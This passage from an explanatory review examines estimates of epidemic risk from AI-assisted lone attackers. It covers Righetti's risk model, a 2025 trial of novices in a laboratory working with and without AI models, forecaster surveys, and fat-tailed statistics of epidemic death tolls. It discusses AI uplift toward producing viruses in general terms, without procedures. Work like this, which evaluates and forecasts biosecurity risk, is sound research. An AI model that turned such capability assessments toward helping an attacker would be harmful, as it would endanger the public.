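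Righetti finds the same pattern with larger changes. Raising laboratory success among science graduates to 10% leaves the median below 10,000 expected deaths a year, and raising their willingness to one per million leaves it below 33,000. Making both changes raises it above 100,000. A laboratory trial can measure only the change in laboratory success, so a government that used one to estimate the whole increase in risk would miss any effect on willingness. That omission would be serious if people are more likely to attempt things they expect to succeed at.

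The number of capable people is a poor measure of risk. In the simulation, AI raises that number elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but raises the risk only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that are less willing to attack than biology PhDs.

### Eleven reviewers who had seen the answer

In March and April 2025, six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model. Each was asked to spend about five hours on it. They read a draft with Righetti's reasoning and estimates, then gave their own range for every input. After seeing what those ranges implied, they gave an overall estimate, which could differ from the model's. They could revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's.

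The expert reviewers' median yearly risk was 0.1% (90% range 0.01–1%), rising to 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) in the AI scenario. Righetti's online summary gives these medians as the study's main result, but in the full text they are the reviewers' figures. The reviewers were more sceptical about capability than the final risk suggests, with a median of 350,000 capable people in the AI scenario, about a third of Righetti's number.

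The agreement is weak evidence that the numbers are right, because the reviewers had seen them before giving their own. Besides anchoring the reviewers, the draft supplied evidence and arguments that gave them more reasons to agree. Righetti acknowledges this and describes it as a tradeoff of giving reviewers more information. The instructions did ask for quick estimates before the reviewers reached the detailed evidence, and comparing those with the final answers would be one way to measure how far the draft moved them.

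Participants in FRI's survey hadn't seen the model, and their median on the most similar question rose from 0.3% to about 2%. That supports the general size of the estimate, though Righetti used other answers from the same survey as inputs. The medians don't show how much the reviewers disagreed. For several inputs, one reviewer's whole 90% range lay above another's.

### Why do so few people try?

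People who work with pathogens often think the debate about AI pays too little attention to motive. Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* reports on interviews with biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience. The interviewees think biological weapons are rare partly because they work badly as weapons. An attacker can't aim a contagious virus or control when it spreads, and can't vaccinate friends and allies without giving the plan away. For almost any political or military aim, a bomb, a gun or a cyberattack is cheaper, faster and more predictable.

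AI might not change that comparison. It can help with planning and buying supplies, but Olvera points out that it gives the same help to people planning bombings and cyberattacks. If every weapon becomes easier to use, attackers have no new reason to choose a virus. The record of organised groups fits this view. According to Righetti, al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person, and COVID-19 doesn't seem to have made either group more interested in biological weapons.

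The opposing argument is that some attackers have no need to aim, because they want to kill as many people as possible and don't care which people. Righetti's examples are doomsday cults, extreme environmentalists and people who believe that humanity should die out. Loners may also be more willing to kill indiscriminately, because they have fewer allies to protect. The novelty of a biological attack might attract someone who wants attention, and a lack of precedent doesn't rule a method out. Al-Qaeda's leaders at first doubted the plan for the September 2001 attacks because it was so large and complicated, but they went ahead with it.

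The two sides mostly agree that very few people want to cause an epidemic today, but disagree about whether more would want to if success became easier. In Righetti's example, someone who expects a 20% chance of success after three months' work seems more likely to start than someone who expects a 1% chance after a year. Historical evidence can't settle the question, because biological weapons have always been both difficult to make and unsuited to most aims.

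Righetti's central estimate takes a middle position by doubling willingness among people without a biology PhD. Not every reviewer accepted this. One considered raising the rate but decided that doing so was too speculative, and another expected the experience of COVID-19 to make people less willing. Olvera accepts that new kinds of attackers could appear, such as people whose lives were ruined by a large economic upheaval. Terrorism also comes in waves, so even a correct average could be badly wrong for a particular year. Jihadist attacks in the West, for example, rose from fewer than 5 a year to more than 15 in the 2010s.

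The model doesn't seem to underestimate how many people would attempt an attack. If people who would fail are as likely to try as people who would succeed, a yearly rate of 0.03 per million among 20 million science graduates means 0.6 attempts a year, or 18 in thirty years. Righetti found about two comparable cases in the public record. The record certainly misses some, because police don't publicise every plot and people give up unnoticed, but it would have to miss about eight in nine to match the model.

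Practitioners also disagree about capability. Olvera quotes two who estimated how many Americans have the skills and access to misuse viral genomes. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 in universities, and up to three times as many including the private sector. Michael Montague, of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute, estimated 40 to 70. They disagreed about how hard one part of the work is and whether anyone would notice it. Righetti's central values imply about 5,600 capable biology PhDs in the United States. If Montague is right, today's risk from that group could be about a hundred times lower than the model's estimate.

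### What can go wrong when people multiply

The model covers a single route to an epidemic. It leaves out states, larger groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, stolen pathogens, accidents and agents that don't spread between people. Righetti therefore suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI at that level of capability. This holds only if the inputs are right, since an overestimate of the risk from one route could exceed the true total for all routes.

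Multiplying the probabilities also requires estimating each one on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Someone who has managed to make a virus is probably more capable and determined than average, and so more likely to avoid being stopped. Righetti estimates that about 20% of novices in general would get past the other obstacles, and writes that the figure should rise to 50% for those who succeed in the laboratory. The tables use 26%, and using 50% instead would raise the risk in the AI scenario from 1.13% to 1.95%.

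The correlation between ability and intent could matter even more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of a million people could make a virus and ten of the million want to. The expected number of people with both traits is 0.1 if the traits are unrelated, but 10 if all ten who want to make a virus are able to. Many lone terrorists are incompetent, which would push the number below 0.1. Dividing people by education captures part of this correlation, but not differences between people with the same degree.

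Forecasters may also underestimate a risk because it has many steps, which Righetti calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". They forget to estimate each step as if the earlier ones had succeeded, or hesitate to give any step a probability near 100%. Six steps at 70% each multiply to 12%, while six at 90% multiply to 53%. Righetti warned the reviewers about this and asked separately for their overall estimates, so that they could override the multiplied result. One reviewer still complained of losing track of their own opinion while working through the steps.

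A figure like 1.05% also looks more exact than it is. The top of its interval is 85 times the bottom, and the central number depends on which average the analyst reports. Righetti gives the median of the simulated risks. If those risks follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the means are about 0.35% today and 2.6% in the AI scenario. Similar models can also lead to opposite conclusions. Righetti notes that Matthew Bunn and John Mueller used such models for nuclear terrorism and disagreed widely about the danger.

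Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox raised a deeper objection in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysis* (2011). Attackers, unlike earthquakes, choose targets and methods in response to defences, and they may know things about their own plans that the analyst doesn't. A fixed probability of attack can therefore be wrong as soon as a government acts on it.

One reply is that a model can include adaptation by attackers. Righetti already raises the estimate of willingness when success becomes easier, and suggests that future work link the two formally. The model also estimates a rate across millions of people, which doesn't require predicting what any one person will do. Insurers estimate next year's burglaries in the same way, although they have far more data. An expert who gives a single overall number also has to make some assumption about adaptation, but leaves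 it unstated.

These replies work better for estimating today's risk than for judging a defence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a safeguard blocks 80 of 100 attempts by one route. If half of the blocked attackers switch to another route where they are half as likely to succeed, they do as much harm as 20 of the original attempts. The safeguard then cuts the risk by 60%, not the 80% we would get by modelling only the first route.

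### OpenAI's severe-harm line

Righetti compares the result with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. The policy defines a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. In the AI scenario, expected deaths rise by 12,000 a year. At $8.75 million per death, a figure based on US government guidance, that is about $105 billion. Righetti concludes that the scenario meets the definition.

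The risk clearly meets the policy's threshold if 12,000 expected deaths count as thousands of deaths. The financial comparison is weaker because the policy refers to hundreds of billions of dollars, and $105 billion is only about one hundred billion. That total also values each death at $8.75 million, which measures what people would pay to avoid a death, not economic damage. Righetti estimates lost economic output at about $570,000 per death, so 12,000 deaths would cost the economy about $7 billion. Using $3 million per death, which an appendix suggests for the world as a whole, would reduce the $105 billion to $36 billion.

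Using means instead of medians raises the estimate. If the simulated deaths also follow a lognormal curve, the mean is about four times the median in both scenarios. AI would then add about 50,000 expected deaths a year, a loss of more than $400 billion at the American rate. This figure is more appropriate because expected deaths are by definition a mean, but it depends heavily on rare, very large epidemics, about which the model is least informative.

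The comparison also mixes two kinds of quantity, because OpenAI's definition describes only how bad an event is, while expected deaths also depend on how likely it is. Every epidemic in the model kills more than 10,000 people and so counts as severe, including those that happen without AI. In the AI scenario, about 99 years in 100 would pass without such an epidemic. To decide whether a 1% yearly chance is acceptable, a company needs a limit on probability as well as on harm. Righetti's other comparison, with the British government's National Risk Register, is better in this respect because the register lists likelihood and impact separately. The AI scenario moves an epidemic caused by a lone attacker into a more worrying category in the register because it becomes more likely, even though the average death toll stays at 2.5 million.

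## What happened to the forecasts when an experiment tested novices?

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran a trial that came close to testing the assumption in Righetti's AI scenario that AI raises laboratory success by 10 points. Righetti was a senior author of the study. Most earlier studies had tested written answers or plans. One of these, an OpenAI study of 100 people cited in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, found at most a mild gain from GPT-4, which could have been due to chance. Active Site put novices in a real laboratory, and FRI asked 77 forecasters to predict the result.

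### The trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attempt five tasks in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

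Three of the tasks formed the core of a process for producing a virus, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The main question was how many people would complete all three. Four of the people with AI (5.2%) and five of those without it (6.6%) did so.

Active Site points out in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that, with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three-quarters. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they found, a trial of this size had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success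 and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The trial gives strong evidence against a very large effect. If 27% of novices could complete the core tasks with AI, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would be about one in a million. If the true rate were 10%, the chance would be about one in nine. A simple confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6 in favour of the AI group, so it excludes the 10-point gain in Righetti's scenario. But Righetti expected most successful science graduates to need at least six months, and an eight-week trial can't show how much AI would help someone who persists that long.

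After seeing the main result, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks, because people succeed at single tasks more often than at the whole sequence. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would provide, and the estimate applies only to a single task. If success at each of three independent tasks became 1.42 times as likely, success at all three would become 2.9 times as likely. But for the three core tasks in the trial, the same statistical model gave an estimate of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

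People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. The steps follow one another, so someone who gets ahead early counts again at each later step, which makes this weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. The clearest gain was in growing human cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without.

None of these percentages is the share of novices who could make a weapon. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, combine the tasks into one continuous process or hide what they were doing. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists. In a post for METR (2026), Righetti describes the trial as a direct test of only one threat, a novice using AI to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

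### Why did strong models help so little?

Novices using a model do worse than the model does alone. On the VCT, a virology troubleshooting test, novices with AI scored 28%, compared with 22% for leading experts without it, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models scored 55–61% with no human involved. AI helps novices much more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 57 novices for eight sets of biology problems, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

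In the laboratory, participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and the groups with and without AI both rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The models were also often wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports what SecureBio and RAND found about one core task when they re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. The task began with a planning step that participants could do entirely on a computer. By the original count, 56 people in the AI group got this step right but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most of the others lacked practical skill. The notebooks showed that only 29 people had used a workable plan in their last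 attempt. The success rate at the practical stage could therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56).

The 29 may have been the most capable participants, so the others might not have done as well even with a correct plan. Still, the distinction between bad advice and poor manual skill matters for forecasts, because a better model can correct the advice more easily than it can make up for the lack of skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

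### What the forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table compares their median predictions for the core tasks with the result.

| | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI | Second figure divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
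| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, largely because they overestimated how well novices would do both with and without AI. Perhaps people who have done a procedure for years forget how hard it was to learn. But on the effect of AI alone, the virologists' ratio of 1.3 was closer to the result than the superforecasters' 2.0.

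These differences between groups are noisy. None of FRI's comparisons was statistically significant at the 5% level, although the virologists' high forecast for the AI group came close. When FRI repeatedly resampled each panel at random from its own members, the order of the three groups stayed the same in more than 75% of the draws. A single trial also can't separate forecasting skill from a habit of giving low numbers, which looks like skill whenever the true rate is low.

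The 15 people who best predicted the trial's results didn't have a very different view of epidemics from the panel as a whole. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk in 2028 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole panel, and the middle half of their estimates still ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%.

### How much the result changed their minds

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

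Bayes' rule gives a way to express the strength of the evidence behind such a change:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the event will happen, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event won't. Moving from a risk of 0.3% (odds of 3 to 997) to 0.2% (2 to 998) implies a likelihood ratio of about two-thirds. Someone who made that change because of the trial must think its result is about two-thirds as likely if there will be a large outbreak in 2028 as if there won't. This is modest evidence, since it would take three independent results of the same strength to bring 0.3% below 0.1%.

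Although the group median fell, 39 of the 65 forecasters did not lower their estimates, and the implied likelihood ratio was 1 for the 30 who made no change. The forecasters had seen one another's answers by the second round, so some may have moved towards the group instead of responding to the trial. FRI had no comparison group that answered again without seeing the results. The median also depends on which forecasters are included. FRI's main text gives a first-round median of 0.3% for all 77 forecasters, but a footnote refers to a chart that gives 0.2% for them. If dropping 12 people can move the median as far as the trial did, the figure of two-thirds is only a rough guide.

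Forecasters could reasonably leave the estimate unchanged, because the outbreak question also covers accidents and attacks by trained biologists or states, and a trial with novices reveals little about those. If the trial changed only their view of novices, cutting the total by a third would make sense only if they had attributed at least a third of it to novices with AI. Forecasters who made such a cut may instead have taken the result as a sign that AI in general is less useful in biology than its test scores suggest.

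### A coherence test

FRI also asked the forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 5% of the AI group succeeded, the median outbreak forecast was 0.3%. The median was 0.7% if 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, and 1.3% if half the AI group succeeded.

These answers allow the same kind of consistency check as the virology forecasts: today's estimate should equal the average of the conditional ones, weighted by how likely each result is. Suppose one forecaster accepts all three figures and gives the results probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%. That person should put today's risk at

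0.90 × 0.3% + 0.08 × 0.7% + 0.02 × 1.3% = 0.35%

Whatever the weights, the average can't be lower than the lowest conditional estimate. The panel's second-round median of 0.2% is lower than all three.

Adding more possible results wouldn't remove the problem. The three conditional forecasts lie close to a straight line, with each extra percentage point of success adding about 0.02 percentage points of risk. After learning the 2025 results, the median forecaster expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat, and the middle half of the answers ran from 6% to 7.5%. On that line, a 7% success rate corresponds to a risk of 0.34%, while an estimate of 0.2% would fit only an expected success rate of zero.

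The first-round estimate of 0.3% fits no better. At that point the panel expected 27% of novices to succeed with mid-2025 models, and presumably at least as many with newer ones. A 27% success rate corresponds to an estimate of about 0.75%.

As in the first survey, group medians can fail this test even if every member passes it, so FRI would have to test each forecaster separately to find out whether individuals fail it. Rounding may explain some of the second-round gap, since few people have a clear sense of how 0.2% differs from 0.3%. It is less convincing for the first round, where the two figures differ by a factor of 2.5.

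### Why did the estimate start at 0.3%?

FRI's two surveys show a similar mismatch. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the first panel's median forecast rose to 1.5% a year if AI matched a top team of virologists on the VCT, which o3 had done months before the second survey. If the second panel agreed with the first, its initial median should have been near 1.5%.

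The gap is too large to be due to chance. Three-quarters of the second panel answered 1% or less, so at most about 19 of the 77 answered higher. If half of all such forecasters put the risk at 1.5% or more, a random sample of 77 would contain so few high answers less than once in 10,000 tries. FRI may have recruited less worried people the second time. The larger share of superforecasters probably made little difference, since superforecasters in the first survey had given answers similar to the experts'.

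Some of the second panel may not have known that AI had passed the test, but many of the biosecurity specialists probably did. Better safeguards could also have lowered the risk in the meantime. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their precautions in 2025. The first panel had expected strong safeguards to make a large difference, but its forecast also assumed mandatory DNA screening, which the United States did not have.

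Before seeing the results, the second panel's median forecaster expected AI to more than double novices' success in the laboratory, yet the panel's median outbreak estimate was still 0.3%. This counts against the possibility that forecasters had concluded that the VCT is a poor guide to practical work.

The questions themselves may have produced the gap. People asked to imagine a striking advance in AI may feel that their estimate should rise, and raise it by more than they would if the advance actually happened. Or their estimate of the overall risk may be too low, because they give a customary small number and think properly about what they already expect AI to do only when a question spells it out. Both mistakes would look the same in the data, and either would also explain why the second panel failed the coherence test. Differences in recruitment and safeguards can't explain that failure,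 because the same people answered both kinds of question.

If the panel's conditional forecasts are too high, 0.3% may be about right and the fivefold increase is exaggerated. If its overall forecasts are too low, its considered view is closer to 0.7% or 1.5%. FRI could find out which by telling a random half of a new panel that AI has already passed the VCT, asking the other half to assume that it has, and comparing their answers. Until someone does this, planners should be wary of multiplying a baseline by five whenever a model passes another test.

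### Waiting for a trial with newer models

As of late November 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September, still relies on the 2025 trial for its evidence on novices in the laboratory. Active Site says it is committed to repeating its trial.

The time such trials take is a bigger drawback than their cost. The first cost $1.9 million, according to METR, which is within the range for leading biology benchmarks, but it took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. Righetti would like a trial every six months, alongside quicker tests of each new model.

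The panel expects slow progress, with 11% of novices succeeding with AI in 2030, but it may have overcorrected. In the planning task that SecureBio and RAND re-examined, 60 people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials. If all of them had used a workable plan and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. If that had also doubled the share completing all three core tasks, the share would have been about 10%, above the panel's forecast for 2026 but far below the 27% it originally expected for 2025.

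A repeat of the experiment with about 75 people in each group would be very likely to detect an increase from 5% to 25%, the result that forecasters say would raise their outbreak estimate to 0.7%. Active Site would need about 2,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 5% and 7%.

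## Why is extinction-scale biological risk treated as a fat tail?

FRI's median estimate of a 0.3% annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths implies at least 300 expected deaths a year. If one in a hundred of those epidemics killed a billion people, those rare cases would add 30,000 expected deaths a year. A distribution has a fat tail when its largest events dominate the average like this.

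Human height has a thin tail. If men's heights follow a bell curve with an average of 175 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm, about 1 man in 44 is taller than 189 cm, 1 in 32,000 is taller than 203 cm, and 1 in a billion is taller than 217 cm. Each extra 14 cm reduces the proportion by a much larger factor than the one before. Extreme heights also hardly affect the average. Adding a man three metres tall to a group of a thousand would raise the group's average by just over a millimetre.

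*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) collects death tolls for 72 epidemics since 429 BC. The median is 76,000 deaths and the average is 4.9 million. Three of the 72 (the Plague of Justinian, the Black Death and the 1918 influenza) account for nearly three-quarters of all the deaths, and leaving out the Black Death alone would lower the average to 3.0 million. Cirillo and Taleb therefore object to comparing epidemics with car accidents, heart attacks or falls from ladders, which don't spread from person to person as infections do.

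Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, points out that an epidemic's growth rate can have a thin tail even though its death toll has a fat one. This happens because growth compounds. Suppose an epidemic of any size has a 50% chance of doubling before it ends. The chance of ten more doublings, which would multiply the toll by about a thousand, is then about 1 in 1,000. If the chance of each doubling is instead 71%, the chance of ten is about 1 in 30. A moderate difference in how well people contain outbreaks can therefore make a huge epidemic about thirty times as likely.

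### The Pareto formula

The simplest formula for a fat tail, the Pareto distribution, also gives an event the same chance of doubling at every size:

P(deaths exceed x, given that they exceed m) = (x/m)^(−a)

Here m is the threshold where the tail starts, and the exponent a determines how quickly larger events become rarer. If m is 100,000 deaths and x is one billion, x/m is 10,000. With a = 0.5, the chance that an epidemic above the threshold kills more than a billion people is 1 in 100. With a = 1, it is 1 in 10,000.

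The exponent also affects the formula's average, which is infinite when a is 1 or less. Events ten times as large are 10^a times as rare, so each tenfold range of sizes contributes 10^(1−a) times as much to the average as the range below it. With a = 2, each range adds a tenth as much as the one below it, and the average is 200,000 deaths. With a = 1, every range adds about 230,000 deaths, so the total grows without limit. With a = 0.5, each range adds about three times as much as the one below it.

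An epidemic cannot kill more people than are alive, so the table assumes a world population of 8 billion and counts any larger result from the formula as 8 billion deaths. All the figures are for epidemics that have already passed 100,000 deaths.

| Exponent a | Chance of exceeding 1 billion deaths | Average toll without a cap | Average toll with a cap | Share of capped average from events above 1 billion |
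|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 100 | Infinite | 56 million | 82% |
| 0.71 | 1 in 690 | Infinite | 8.9 million | 63% |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | Infinite | 1.2 million | 25% |
| 2 | 1 in 100 million | 200,000 | 200,000 | Less than 0.01% |

The cap makes every average finite, but for low exponents the average depends heavily on where the cap is. Lowering the cap from 8 billion deaths to 100 million would reduce the average from 56 million to about 6 million with a = 0.5, but would make almost no difference with a = 2.

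Past events are also a poor guide to the average when the tail is this fat. With a = 0.5, epidemics that kill more than a billion people account for most of the expected deaths, but a record of 50 epidemics has about a 60% chance of containing none of them. Averaging a record without one would greatly underestimate the risk.

### What the historical record shows

The other main dataset comes from Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*. They collected data on 476 epidemics since 1600 to estimate how common large ones are compared with small ones. They based the estimate only on epidemics that ended by 1945, because vaccines and effective treatments changed how later ones ended.

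| | Cirillo and Taleb | Marani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period used for the curve | 429 BC to April 2020 | 1600 to 1945 |
| Epidemics | 72, each with more than 1,000 deaths | 395, of which 182 have a known death toll |
| What they measure | Total deaths | Deaths per thousand people in the world per year |
| Epidemics in the fitted tail | 25, with more than about 200,000 deaths | 151, above 0.001 deaths per thousand per year |
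| Exponent a | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The exponents are similar, and both are below 1. But both datasets include the well-known epidemics between 1600 and 1945, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from separate records. The datasets also measure different things. An epidemic that kills 30 million people over a century can have a lower intensity, in deaths per year, than one that kills a million people in a few months.

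Cirillo and Taleb's exponent is very uncertain because it depends on only 25 epidemics. Their standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.7. Under the simple Pareto formula, the chance that an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths goes on to kill a billion people could then be anywhere from about 1 in 30 to less than 1 in 4 million. They acknowledge that more data might yield a finite average, but they think the evidence as a whole favours an exponent below 1.

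The death tolls are also uncertain. Cirillo and Taleb's sources give 25 to 100 million deaths for the Plague of Justinian, 75 to 200 million for the Black Death and 17 to 100 million for the 1918 influenza. Marani and colleagues use 32 million for the influenza, while Cirillo and Taleb use 58.5 million, the midpoint of their range.

Both teams tested whether such errors matter. Cirillo and Taleb changed every death toll at random by up to 20% in 10,000 copies of their data, and in another test removed up to seven epidemics at a time. The exponent stayed below 1 throughout. Estimates for the worst epidemics differ by much more than 20%, but Cirillo and Taleb report that the conclusion also holds with all the lowest or all the highest estimates. Marani and colleagues allowed for errors of up to 50%. These random changes partly cancel out, so they don't show what would happen if chroniclers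 exaggerated the largest plagues but not the smaller ones.

Researchers also disagree about the shape of the curve. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) reanalyses the same 72 epidemics and finds that a Pareto tail is possible but not established. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) reports that a truncated log-normal curve fits the tail equally well or better. A log-normal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) has a finite average even without a cap, because its tail eventually falls faster than any Pareto tail.

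For the epidemics that concern planners, the choice of curve matters less than it may seem. If an epidemic kills more than 100,000 people, a log-normal curve drawn through Cirillo and Taleb's median and 90th percentile (6.5 million deaths) puts the chance that it kills more than a billion at about 1 in 150. The Pareto formula with their exponent puts it at about 1 in 300. The log-normal fit is rough, but it shows that a curve without a fat tail in the strict sense can still make enormous epidemics fairly likely. There is good evidence that a few epidemics account for most of the deaths, but much weaker evidence that the tail follows one particular formula.

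### Where to cut the curve

Estimating an average death toll from these data requires deciding how to treat epidemics larger than any on record. Cirillo and Taleb transform the death tolls so that those far below the world population hardly change (the Black Death's 137.5 million becomes about 139 million), while a toll equal to the whole population becomes infinite. This lets them fit a curve with no upper limit and then convert the result back. The method raises the average for epidemics above 200,000 deaths from 13.9 million in the raw data to 20.1 million, and the average for all 72 epidemics from 4.9 million to 7 million.

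Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, needed an average to work out how much governments should spend on vaccine factories before the next pandemic. They used Marani and colleagues' curve but capped intensity at 17.8 deaths per thousand people per year, counting anything more intense as exactly that bad. The cap is the intensity of the 1918 influenza if it killed 100 million people over three years, the highest estimate they considered credible.

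The expected loss of life from pandemics is worth $519 billion a year with the cut and $1,283 billion without it. These figures are based on a value of $1.3 million per death, adjusted for future growth and discounting. Without those adjustments, they correspond to about 240,000 and 590,000 expected deaths a year. More than half of the expected loss without the cut therefore comes from epidemics deadlier than the highest estimate for 1918, and the data since 1600 contain no example of one.

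Removing the cut matters much less for lost economic output, which rises only from $112 billion to $118 billion a year. Glennerster and colleagues estimate from five past epidemics that ten times as many deaths cause only about three times the loss of output. The largest epidemics therefore don't dominate average economic losses, even though they dominate average deaths. Whether a risk has a fat tail can depend on which kind of harm an analyst counts.

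Glennerster and colleagues also found that an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 should happen about once every 105 years, while the 2021 paper by Marani and colleagues gives 59 years. Glennerster and colleagues used a version of that work revised in 2023, and both teams assumed that epidemics would continue at the frequency seen between 2000 and 2019. The estimates differ nearly twofold even for an epidemic on the scale of a recent one, which suggests caution about estimates for much larger epidemics.

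To estimate an average death toll for the model of lone attackers, Righetti compared several of these sources. Because Marani and Glennerster count deaths per year, Righetti assumed each epidemic lasts two years. Most of the sources then imply an average of 1 to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers that range to 0.4 to 1.1 million. The source with the 4.5 million average must therefore get at least three-quarters of it from epidemics above 100 million deaths. A study of twentieth-century influenza gives a higher average of about 20 million deaths per epidemic.

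Righetti's 2.5 million is in the middle of the range that includes the largest epidemics. Leaving those epidemics out would reduce the model's expected deaths by a factor of roughly two to six, which is a large change but smaller than the hundredfold uncertainty about how many people would attempt an attack.

### Forecasters against the historical curve

On Marani and colleagues' curve, about 1 in 80 epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people would kill more than 100 million, if each lasted two years. Forecasters in FRI's survey, especially the subject-matter experts, thought human-caused epidemics of that size were far less likely than the curve implies. Righetti suggests the forecasters may think a virus that deadly is much harder to design deliberately.

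A curve that includes the worst historical epidemics may exaggerate how often a modern epidemic would become as large. Seven of Cirillo and Taleb's 72 epidemics would have killed more than 100 million people if they had killed the same share of today's population. Plague caused three of the seven, and antibiotics can now treat it. Two others struck Mexico in the sixteenth century, when its people had no immunity to diseases that Europeans had brought. Marani and colleagues let the frequency of epidemics change over time but assume that the mix of large and small ones stays the same, so their method can't account for medicine that works better against some diseases than others.

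Attackers also face limits that natural epidemics don't. A lone attacker may choose the virus that is easiest to make over the one that would kill the most people. Righetti also notes the opposite possibility, that someone trying to cause harm should produce fewer very small outbreaks than nature does. One reviewer of Righetti's model expected trained biologists to cause 100 to 1,000 times as much harm as science graduates. If that is even partly right, a single curve for all human-caused epidemics would be wrong for both groups.

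The main argument for giving the historical curve some weight is that COVID-19 killed about 21 million people, by the estimate Glennerster and colleagues use, despite modern hospitals and vaccines. Forecasters have no record of deliberate epidemics to check their estimates against, and their answers about outbreak risk have been hard to reconcile with one another. They may also underestimate the risk of events that have never happened. Carpenter and colleagues call the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". The curve has a similar problem, because using it means assuming that future epidemics will follow the pattern of past ones.

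The forecasters have the stronger argument for expecting fewer giant epidemics from lone attackers who copy known viruses. But nobody has good evidence for how many fewer, so their arguments don't justify setting the chance to zero. The case for greatly lowering the chance is weaker for skilled teams, and weaker still if AI helps them find more dangerous viruses. In Righetti's scenario where AI provides that kind of help, the average toll rises from 2.5 million to 10 million.

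### From a billion deaths to extinction

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* calls pandemics a "potentially existential risk for humanity". *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) argues more directly that pandemics are a source of existential risk because the exponent is below 1, which makes the risk apparently infinite.

An infinite average doesn't establish that extinction is likely. Cirillo and Taleb explain that the infinity comes from ignoring the size of the world population. The chance of extinction also changes gradually as the exponent, a, falls below 1. Under the formula, an epidemic above 100,000 deaths has about a 1 in 90,000 chance of reaching 8 billion when a = 1.01 and the average is finite, compared with about 1 in 71,000 when a = 0.99 and the average is infinite.

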